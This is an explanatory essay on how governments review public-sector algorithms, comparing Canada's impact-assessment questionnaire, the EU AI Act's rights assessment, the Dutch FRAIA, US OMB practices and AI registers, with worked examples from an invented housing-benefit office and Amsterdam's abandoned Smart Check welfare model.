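These episodes can't show how often the force follows advice. The committee had worked for about five years before anyone fully assessed its impact. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) call their study, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, preliminary. The lead researcher, Marion Oswald, also chairs the committee, according to the introduction to Oswald's *Bridging the gap*, so the study had unusually good access but limited independence. Even a reliable percentage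 could mislead, because it is much easier for a force to add some variables to an analysis than to abandon a tool. A force could follow nine pieces of advice in ten and still reject the most important one.

Other forces have similar committees. A UK Government report cites a 2022 survey in which 22 of the 23 police forces that replied had an ethics committee, though their membership varied. England and Wales have 43 forces. The report suggests that a national body could help the committees make their advice more consistent and share lessons.

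NICE worked with an outside research organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, on how it adopts AI. The institute's *Care and consideration* (2026), written with NICE, focuses on tools for internal processes. Patients never see these tools but can still be affected by them. If a language model helps staff sift through clinical trials and misses an important one, the mistake could carry through to advice on which treatments the health service should offer.

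The institute set out to find the conditions under which a public body could adopt, evaluate and govern AI ethically. The timing made sense because NICE had developed an internal guide for validating generative AI tools, which *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE* describes, and planned to give all its staff access to generative AI in 2026/27. The findings should help other organisations, as there is little guidance on many internal uses. It is harder for a partner to ask whether NICE's own checks have ever stopped a bad tool, especially as NICE was apparently also the customer. Stotles lists a contract titled *Ethical and Effective Adoption and Governance of AI Use at NICE*.

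The people a system affects can judge it too. The innovation charity Nesta ran a public advisory process on Magic Notes, a tool that drafts records of social workers' conversations. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) describes the resulting recommendations, which included rules on consent, a way for staff to report problems, and monitoring of waiting times and social workers' job satisfaction. A technical test of the transcripts would have covered none of these. Nesta's Kathy Peach described the process as a way to build confidence and trust, and a panel convened for that purpose may find it harder to conclude that nobody should use the tool.

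### When values conflict

The housing-benefit office has to know which tenants are disabled to check whether its score treats them unfairly, but some tenants would rather not say. The UK Government uses this conflict between fairness and privacy as an example. It advises teams to involve the communities affected, consult human rights law, ask whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and monitor the results. This is sensible advice on how to think about the conflict, but the government does not specify who decides.

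Speed and individual attention conflict more often, and the office can estimate the trade-off. Suppose 40 tenants a month miss the deadline for sending payslips. Phoning each of them before suspending any payment takes 15 minutes, or ten hours in total. If a review takes an hour, caseworkers will complete 90 reviews a month instead of 100. If 40% of flagged cases contain an error, they will miss four wrong awards. The office must weigh those four errors against warning 40 people before their rent money stops. I doubt many councillors would find that hard, but it is a decision about public money and hardship that data scientists have no mandate to make.

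Claims about efficiency can hide the choice of values. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports on a briefing in which the institute warned that such claims often overlook service quality, staff wellbeing, equity and the cost of putting the tools in place. If hours are the only measure, the 40 telephone calls count as waste.

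The law settles some conflicts in advance. Even when reviews are running late, the office can't set aside its equality duty or a tenant's right to a fair hearing. Within the law, elected councillors or ministers are the right people to decide who should bear the disadvantages of a faster service, and the senior responsible owner can settle smaller matters and record the reasons. An ethics committee can advise on both. The supplier shouldn't make either kind of decision, but the default threshold in its software may determine the outcome before anyone at the office notices there is a choice.

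### Are principles too vague to matter?

A principle such as fairness may rule nothing out, because few people oppose it. The officials who ran Robodebt could have endorsed all seven British principles and carried on averaging people's pay. Scores don't help much. *GDS updates Data Ethics Framework* reported that teams could rate themselves from one to five on the principles in the 2020 version, but a four for fairness doesn't show how likely a tenant is to face a pointless review.

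NHS England has similarly observed that there are few practical examples of ethical AI in health, despite a proliferation of guidance. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that government still had no way to measure whether its oversight of AI was working (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). In 2020 CSPL asked the government to clarify which principles governed AI in the public sector, and in 2023 the government proposed five more for regulators to interpret.

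Friedler and Selbst offer the best answer to this objection. They accept that high-level principles are not enough to run an organisation, and argue that a large one needs "intermediate instruments" to turn principles into instructions. These documents have to be specific enough for an agency to follow and for somebody else to check its compliance, but general enough to cover very different uses, which in the US government range from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing the risk of suicide among veterans. Their main example is the OMB memoranda, under which an agency that doesn't meet the minimum practices has to stop using the system until it does, unless it obtains a waiver or an extension.

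Friedler and Selbst's strongest evidence is that the Trump administration kept most of the structure even though it disagreed with its predecessor about equity. This suggests that a government needs such documents to function, whatever its politics. But Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden memorandum, so the two are not detached observers. Keeping a rule on paper also doesn't prove that agencies obey it.

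The UK framework partly meets this standard. It requires every project to have a named owner, and central departments that deal with the public to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. Its advice on telephone and paper routes is much less strict. Under the framework, a team "should not" use a system it can't make safe enough, which leaves that judgement to the people who built or bought the system.

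An intermediate instrument for housing benefit might require every office to compare, before launch and once a year, how often its score flags correct awards in different groups. The office would have to set a limit in advance, publish the result and suspend the score if the result exceeds the limit. Each office could still choose its own groups and limit. If the invented office had allowed one group's rate to be at most double another's, it would now have to suspend its score.

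## How does an impact assessment turn values into requirements?

If each office sets its own limit on unfair flags, a lax office can allow many. A government that wants similar care everywhere must specify in advance which safeguards each system needs. In Canada, departments fill in a questionnaire, and the score determines how strict the rules are. The European Union requires a written account of who could be harmed, the Dutch government gives a mixed team open questions to debate, and US federal agencies have a list of practices they must follow to keep using a system.

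### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The government revised the directive and the questionnaire together in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans have used the questionnaire, and that the officials in charge call it a work in progress.

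The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefit. It covers both rule-based software and machine learning if they assist or replace human judgement. It leaves out software that only does a calculation or applies a clear legal condition, such as a minimum age.

Where a department draws that line can determine whether it has to complete the questionnaire for a tool. Robodebt's averaging should have been in scope because it replaced the judgement of officers who used to ask employers for exact pay details, but a department keen to avoid the questionnaire could have called it a calculation, since it was arithmetic. In the invented housing-benefit office, the fraud score is clearly in scope. The chatbot may not be, because the Government of Canada lists a chatbot that directs clients to government websites as an example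 outside the directive. The department might therefore never complete the questionnaire for the tool that told the tenant she had six weeks.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* asks 65 questions about risk in six areas, and the answers can add up to 169 points. The last column of the table below gives invented points for the housing-benefit office's fraud score, as if the office were a Canadian department.

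| Risk area | Questions | Most points | Invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: why the department wants automation, and whom it serves | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System: who built it and who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm: how it works and whether anyone can explain it | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision: which kinds of decision it affects | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact: what it can do to people | 20 | 52 | 33 |
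| Data: where the data comes from and how sensitive it is | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) expresses fairness as several questions. The team has to say whether it has checked for proxies, whether the training data represents the people served, and whether the system works equally well for people of different ages, races and disabilities. It also has to say how badly someone could suffer if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. To answer that, the office would have to consider both the tenant who loses her rent money and the underpaid tenant whose file ranks 4,000th.

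Many of the impact questions use a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", so the points depend on personal judgement. One official may rate a month without housing benefit as a moderate impact, while a colleague who has seen an eviction rates it higher. Team members must explain their choices in writing, and an outsider can learn more from those explanations than from the points.

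Another 41 questions cover what the department does to mitigate the risks. Four are about consultation and are worth up to 10 points. The other 37 are worth up to 67 points and cover safeguards such as a log of overrides, training on automation bias, a way for clients to challenge a decision, and records of which software version was in use. The team answers all the questions at the design stage, when it can earn points for what it plans to do, and must answer them again before launch for the system it actually built.

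### One point either side of the line

The department first works out whether it has earned a discount. If its mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, it takes 15% off its risk score. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which sets the level:

| Level | Percentage | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

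The hypothetical office has 90 of 169 possible risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. It needs at least 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points, or 62 points, to qualify for the score reduction.

| Mitigation points | Share of 77 | Risk score after any discount | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 80.5% | 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 | 45% | II |

One extra point therefore moves the office down a level, and the 15 points after that make no difference. The same discount lowers any system with between 86 and 99 risk points from Level III to Level II. It can also move a system with as many as 149 of the 169 points out of the top level.

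There is a good case for some discount, because it gives teams a reason to do the mitigation work, and a fraud score is safer when trained staff use it and somebody logs each override. But all mitigation points count equally towards the 62 needed for the discount. A team that earns no points for consultation can still collect 67 elsewhere, so it can qualify without speaking to any claimants.

Some of the points that earn the discount come from safeguards for human decision-makers, such as the training on automation bias. But once those points bring the office down to Level II, the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision, so the office can remove the people those safeguards were meant to support.

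Adding up points from different areas also means that well-managed data and a simple algorithm can offset severe harm in the total. A system with the worst answer to all 20 impact questions and no points anywhere else would score 52, which is 31% and only Level II. No real system would look quite like that, because software that can cause severe harm usually picks up points for its data and purpose as well. Canada could prevent such offsetting by setting a minimum level, such as Level III for any system with irreversible effects.

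### What the level changes

Appendix C of the directive lists the duties at each level. The software can make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already had this division. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for the 2025 revision, kept it and added detail. At the lower levels, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system. At the higher levels, they also review its output for accuracy and appropriateness.

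The invented office has to leave each suspension to a caseworker if it has 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the directive's human-involvement rule would allow the software to suspend payments by itself, provided the system stayed at Level II. The office would first have to redo the questionnaire, because moving from partial to full automation changes what the system does and could raise its risk score.

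The level also determines who must approve the system. Under the 2024 draft, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme could approve a system at Level I or II. A Level III system needed approval from the deputy head, the most senior official in the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The draft also required staff who work with Level III and IV systems to have recurring training on how the technology works.

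The peer review requirement, by contrast, is the same on both sides of the line in this example. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one outside expert at Levels II and III, and at least two, writing separate reports, at Level IV. Level I systems need no peer review. The discount therefore affects peer review at the other boundaries. A system with between 44 and 49 risk points starts at Level II, but with 62 mitigation points it falls to Level I and no longer needs peer review.

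Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. They first check the questionnaire against the evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then look at matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and whether the system is ready for use.

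The department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and writes the response to their report. An assistant deputy minister considers both documents before launch, and the department publishes the report or a plain-language summary. Publication can embarrass the department, but the guide gives reviewers no power to block the launch.

Two published assessments illustrate how real systems score, though both used an older version of the questionnaire, so their points don't match today's scale. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which handles pay for federal employees, assessed an AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* records 54 risk points, cut to 46 by the 15% discount, and a result of Level II. The other system helps sort the employment insurance workload so that staff can deal with active claims first. It scored 30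 points and was rated Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. At that level it needed neither peer review nor direct human involvement.

A low impact level may well be right for a tool that only puts files in order, but that order determines how long people wait for money, as claimants in North Tyneside found.

### When nobody knows the answer

Teams that don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a team that doesn't know whether it logs overrides gets no credit for logging them. But for risk questions, it means the department records a danger it hasn't investigated as a small one.

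Suppose the invented office doesn't know how long the effects of a suspension last or whether tenants can recover from them, and that accurate answers would account for six of its 90 points. Following the instruction, it records 84 points, or 49.7%, which puts it at Level II without any mitigation points. If it had followed up with its suspended tenants and found evictions, it would have stayed at Level III.

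The instruction makes more sense at the design stage, when a team can't yet know much about the finished system. The second assessment should then replace guesses with facts, and a peer reviewer may notice if it doesn't. But only systems at Level II or above get a peer reviewer, so if unknown answers lower a system to Level I, the person most likely to question those answers never sees them. Members of the public can read the published assessment, but they will struggle to tell when a low answer means the team never checked.

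Some questions now have an "unsure" option with space for an explanation, including those on whether the training data is representative or biased. This is an improvement because it records what the team doesn't know. Most of the questions about harm to people have no such option. A safer rule would give any unknown risk the highest score until the team has assessed it. Some early projects would then look more dangerous than they are, but the team could correct their scores by doing the research before launch.

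### The European assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk AI systems. The assessment involves no score. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt from this duty.

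High-risk systems include those that help public authorities assess eligibility for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A fraud score for housing benefit is probably high-risk. Its supplier couldn't rely on the Act's exemption for systems that only do preparatory work, because a fraud score profiles people and the exemption doesn't cover systems that do.

If the invented office were in the EU, its assessment would have six parts:

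| What Article 27 requires | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | To rank 6,000 claims, so that caseworkers can review the top 100 |
| For how long and how often | Every month, for two years |
| Which groups it is likely to affect | All claimants, especially those with irregular pay |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Needless reviews, and suspended rent money after a missed deadline |
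| How human oversight will work | A caseworker can reject any flag and decides every suspension |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain | Restore payments within two days, and have a named official who can switch the score off |

The office then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but the office doesn't have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment.

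Many offices will already have done part of this work. EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. In the invented office, that assessment would cover why it needs tenants' payslips, who can see them, how they are protected and what the risks to tenants are. Under Article 27, the office can build on that assessment and add only what is missing, such as how the caseworker's oversight works in practice.

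Reusing a data protection assessment saves duplication, but the danger is that an office will hand the whole job to its data protection officer. A score can use accurate, secure and lawfully collected data and still flag far more correct awards in one group than in another. An office can also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the supplier. The supplier may know how often its model is wrong, but it won't know that this office suspends payments after a month without telephoning first.

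Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2027 date covers public-service uses such as benefits, policing and migration. The 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, and Article 27 doesn't apply to those.

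The 2024 Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus did not change that date, though an authority relying on it should check the transitional rules in the amended Article 111. If the date holds, a benefits office that already has a fraud score could use it for almost four more years before the Act requires the office to assess the score's effect on fundamental rights.

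### The Dutch questions

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior commissioned Utrecht University to write a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). It came out in 2021, with an English version in 2022. The FRAIA guides a team through a series of discussions and doesn't assign points or levels. The team should include people with different kinds of knowledge, such as a manager, a lawyer, a data scientist and someone whose work the algorithm will affect. For each question, the guide suggests who should help answer it.

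The first part of the assessment covers why the organisation wants an algorithm, which values it hopes to serve and what legal basis it has. The second covers the data and the algorithm itself. The team uses the third to work out what staff will do with the results and who can step in. A data scientist may assume that caseworkers will treat a score as a hint, while a caseworker knows that her manager expects an explanation every time she ignores one. If they have to answer the question together, they may discover this mismatch before launch.

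The fourth part deals with fundamental rights, in seven steps. The Dutch recovery rule, which could cost a family €12,000 over a missing €500, is a good test of them:

1. The team identifies the rights at stake. Here they would include property, family life and freedom from discrimination.
2. It checks whether specific laws already govern them.
3. It judges how serious the interference is. Repaying a year's allowance can put a family in debt for years.
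4. It states the aim, which is to recover money that people weren't entitled to.
5. It asks whether the method would achieve that aim. Demanding €12,000 would recover some money, though many families can't pay.
6. It looks for a less harmful way to do the same thing. Reclaiming only the part of the allowance that matches the shortfall is an obvious one.
7. It weighs the aim against the harm that remains.

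The rule fails at the sixth step, and people can see why without understanding machine learning. But a team would reach that step only if, in the third part, it had traced what happens to a flagged family up to the repayment demand.

This method depends on the team's judgement. A good team can find a problem that no form covers. A rushed team, or one where the junior lawyer is afraid to contradict the project leader, can fill in the same pages and reach the answer its managers wanted. Two offices using identical software may therefore reach opposite conclusions, and an auditor will find it hard to tell which assessment was done badly.

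### The American minimum practices

OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to first decide whether their AI is high-impact. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or government services, health, or public safety. This can be the case even if a human makes the final decision. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees about its own system must document why.

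The phrase "a principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a review can leave a tenant without rent money for a month, it seems right to count the choice of whom to review as an action with a significant effect. But the invented office's manager could argue that a suspension is based on the tenant's file, not the score, and would have an incentive to do so if they wanted to avoid the extra work.

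For high-impact AI, an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the conditions in which staff will use it.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.
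7. Seek feedback from users and the public, and take it into account.

The impact assessment is only one item on the list. The agency uses it to describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. The signature is useful because, if the system later goes wrong, it identifies who knew what might happen and went ahead.

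Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Canada's questionnaire has no direct equivalent to this rule, since even the highest score leads to more safeguards and a more senior approver, but never to an automatic refusal.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must track waivers, reconsider them every year and report them to OMB. Small, time-limited pilots can also go ahead without following every practice. The officer who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants it, and often has the job of encouraging that agency to use more AI, so preventing unjustified waivers depends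 largely on whether OMB and the public examine the reasons.

The main changes from the Biden administration's memorandum, M-24-10, concern unequal treatment and what people affected by the system learn about it.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with extra duties | Two categories: rights-impacting and safety-impacting | One category: high-impact |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Required |
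| Independent evaluation | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Human review of decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI | Required |
| Feedback | From affected communities and the public | From users and the public |
| Checks for unfair differences between groups | Separate practices, before and during use | No separate practice |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
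| Opting out of AI in favour of a human | Required in some cases | Dropped |
| Waivers, and a duty to stop using systems that don't comply | Yes | Yes |

An agency can still study differences between groups when it considers civil rights in its impact assessment, and anti-discrimination law still applies. But the invented office found its problem by comparing how often its fraud score flagged correct awards in different groups, and an agency could now test a fraud score thoroughly without making that comparison.

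The right to a human review survived, but the loss of the notice requirement weakens it. The tenant can ask for a review only if she knows about the decision and has some idea what to dispute. If her letter says she failed to report a change of job and doesn't mention a fraud score, she will argue about the job rather than the score.

### What each method can miss

A scoring system misses whatever its designers left out or gave too few points. Its results are easy to compare and have immediate consequences, which makes them worth manipulating. Officials who know that 62 points means they don't need a deputy head's signature will look for the easiest way to score 62 points. Outsiders can at least check a published answer. If an office says it logs overrides, a journalist or a member of parliament can ask to see the log.

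A narrative assessment, such as the FRAIA or the one Article 27 requires, can cover issues that a questionnaire leaves out, but the writer decides how much they matter. An office could describe the risk to tenants with irregular pay accurately and at length, then carry on as before. Neither a questionnaire nor a narrative assessment sets a level of harm at which the office has to stop.

A checklist is better at getting agencies to act, because a missing item is obvious and, in the American case, should end the use of the system. It is a much worse measure of quality. An agency can meet the requirement for pre-deployment testing by trying a score on ten easy cases, and the requirement for public feedback by inviting comments on a web page nobody visits. The initial classification is another weak point, since the checklist applies only to systems that the agency classes as high-impact.

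Robodebt is a hard test for all of them, because its central fault was that it lacked legal authority, and some officials knew this. In Canada, a team has to consult its lawyers at the concept stage and answer yes or no when asked whether the project needs new legal authority. Officials who left the problem out of a Cabinet proposal could also have answered no. But the department would have had to publish that answer with the name of the responsible assistant deputy minister, and a welfare lawyer might have read it. A Dutch team would have had to write out the legal basis, which is harder to fake than a tick in a box, though managers could still have overruled the lawyer or left her off the team. None of the seven American practices is a check on legal authority, but a proper pre-deployment test would have exposed the false debts, which might have been enough to stop the scheme.

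That assumes the rules would have applied. The definitions of AI in the AI Act and the OMB memoranda exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Of the three damaging schemes, only the Dutch one used a model that would clearly have counted as AI. A benefits agency in the EU or the US could repeat Michigan's quarterly averaging without triggering the AI assessment.

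## Do these reviews change what public bodies deploy?

An agency subject to these rules can still leave its assessment unfinished, complete it without writing anything useful, or describe the risks well and then deploy exactly what it had planned. A count of completed assessments therefore can't show whether they were informative or changed what agencies deployed.

Most of the evidence comes from AI registers, and few governments have to publish one. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of 135 countries required disclosure of government AI systems, using data up to September 2025. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey of 36 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In that survey, 35 of the governments used AI,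 but only three had a mandatory repository of uses and another ten had a voluntary one. The figures below therefore come from unusually open governments.

### What American and Canadian agencies filled in

US federal agencies list their AI uses in an inventory. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, November 2026) compares the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 3,611 over those releases.

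Systems were hard to follow from year to year because agencies renamed them and the 2024 file had no identification numbers. The researchers first linked entries whose titles matched. A program then scored the remaining pairs on how similar their titles, descriptions and offices were, and one researcher checked the most likely matches by hand. This linked 1,332 uses from 2024 to 2025. The researchers compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, so they didn't mistake a question the government had dropped for one an agency had stopped answering. They could see only what agencies published, which may differ from what staff did.

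In 2024, agencies rated 272 of the matched uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the labels that "high-impact" later replaced. A year later, 44 of those uses were not classified as high-impact.

| Category in 2025 | Uses | Did the agency have to explain the change? |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | No, the use stayed in the top category |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | 16 | Yes |
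| Not high-impact | 28 | No, and 18 entries gave no reason |

When an agency moves an AI use out of the high-impact category, it no longer has to report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for that use. Some of the 44 changes may have been correct, since the definition had also changed and agencies moved 13 other uses into the category. But if an agency gives no reason for a change, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting the classification or avoiding the reporting duty.

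The reasons that agencies did give often explained little. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its "presumed high-impact, but not" entries, and it only restated the official definition. Within the department, the Office of Justice Programs listed PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

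Among the high-impact systems already in use, 44.9% of entries left the question about potential impacts blank. That sounds like widespread neglect, but 94 of the 102 blanks came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs health care and benefits for former members of the armed forces. Only 18.1% of the entries reported that the agency had established training for the people who operate the system. Every Justice entry described training as in progress, and every VA entry left the question blank. (Whether training helps operators catch errors is a separate matter.)

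Very few uses can be compared directly over time. Only 26 of the matched uses had to report on an impact assessment in both years, and nine of those had an answer in 2024 but a blank in 2025.

The 2025 answers also came before agencies' April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place. According to press reports that Das and colleagues cite, the VA completed its answers for most uses after the deadline and moved the others into categories that don't require answers. The deadline evidently led the VA to fill in the forms, but it may also have given the agency a reason to reclassify systems it hadn't finished assessing.

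Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% were for government employees to use. Few entries mentioned a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The paper also cites a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment.

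These figures don't prove that departments are widely breaking the rules, because many of the registered tools translate, summarise or help write computer code, and Canada's directive doesn't require an assessment for software that plays no part in a decision about a client. The gaps matter more for tools such as Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check a flag. Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa applications, doesn't appear in the register, at least under that name.

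### What outsiders can learn from a completed form

A completed answer can contain no useful information. For example, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already using a tool to screen job applicants' CVs when it wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". A count of completed answers would treat this the same as a careful list of who might be wrongly rejected.

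The questions change as well. The American form had 62 fields in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The questions the government dropped included whether the AI could act without direct human involvement (the answer was no in more than 60% of entries) and whether people could opt out in favour of a human. The new form added questions about operator training and fail-safes. Readers can now find out whether an agency has trained the operators of a high-impact system, but not whether an operator must approve its output before it takes effect.

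The American form is still more ambitious than most. Das and Guha compared registers and other repositories covering 72 countries, and only the US one included a question about appeals. It also had the lowest completion rate, with agencies filling in an average of 54.9% of the fields compared. Argentina's register was 100% complete but had only five of those fields, so ranking governments by completeness alone would favor those that request the least information.

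Dutch registers often state only that an assessment took place. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one municipality's register entry for Avola, rule-based software that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. They worked with eight people from the municipality, an ombudsman's office and civil society groups. The entry recorded that the municipality had done a data protection assessment and a FRAIA, the Dutch rights assessment for algorithms, but omitted their dates, participants and findings.

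The municipality let the researchers read the FRAIA itself. They found no evidence that the software violated anyone's rights. But in answer to the question about how the municipality measured errors, someone had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Nobody had been tracking errors, so the municipality could not have known that they were marginal. The study is small and covers only one tool, but it is a rare example of what a "yes" in a register may mean in practice.

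Other registers contain even less. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, audited two voluntary German platforms. On the one for federal agencies, the data protection assessment fields were empty for every system they analysed. The same paper summarises a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Amsterdam published one of the world's first registers, but the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists a face-comparison tool as "impactful" and in use, with the impact assessment field left blank.

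### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam also provides the best-documented case of a review that ended with a city dropping a system. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the case, and their account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The investigation may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

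The team took more precautions than most. It chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its results, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment and a FRAIA, and describes training and written instructions to counter automation bias. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

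Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard in autumn 2021 about the city's plan to run every benefit applicant's data through a model. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that the plan was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the project history on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council specifically objected to the use of year of birth, and the team responded to the advice by removing variables that could discriminate. The city continued building the model.

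The team measured fairness by checking whether applicants from different groups were equally likely to be investigated needlessly. It applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before they automate a task.

| Who chose the cases | Who was more likely to face a needless investigation |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | People without Dutch nationality, and men |
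| Corrected model, in testing | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. To correct this, the team gave less weight in training to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationals. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

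From April 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and an employee also reviewed each one. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at picking the right ones. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' data, so reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real records and returned the totals. The tests showed that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children, something the city had not checked for.

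The city, by contrast, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the pilot model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance deserves more weight because Lighthouse published its method and code, while the city's summary gives no figures. The two accounts of bias may conflict less than they seem to, because a pilot of this size can't measure small differences well. If a model had the same 5% chance of wrongly flagging anyone in two groups of 800, it would wrongly flag about 40 people in each. But a gap of ten or more, such as 45 against 35, would occur by chance in over a quarter of such pilots.

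Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another year of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended stopping. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain it could prevent discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

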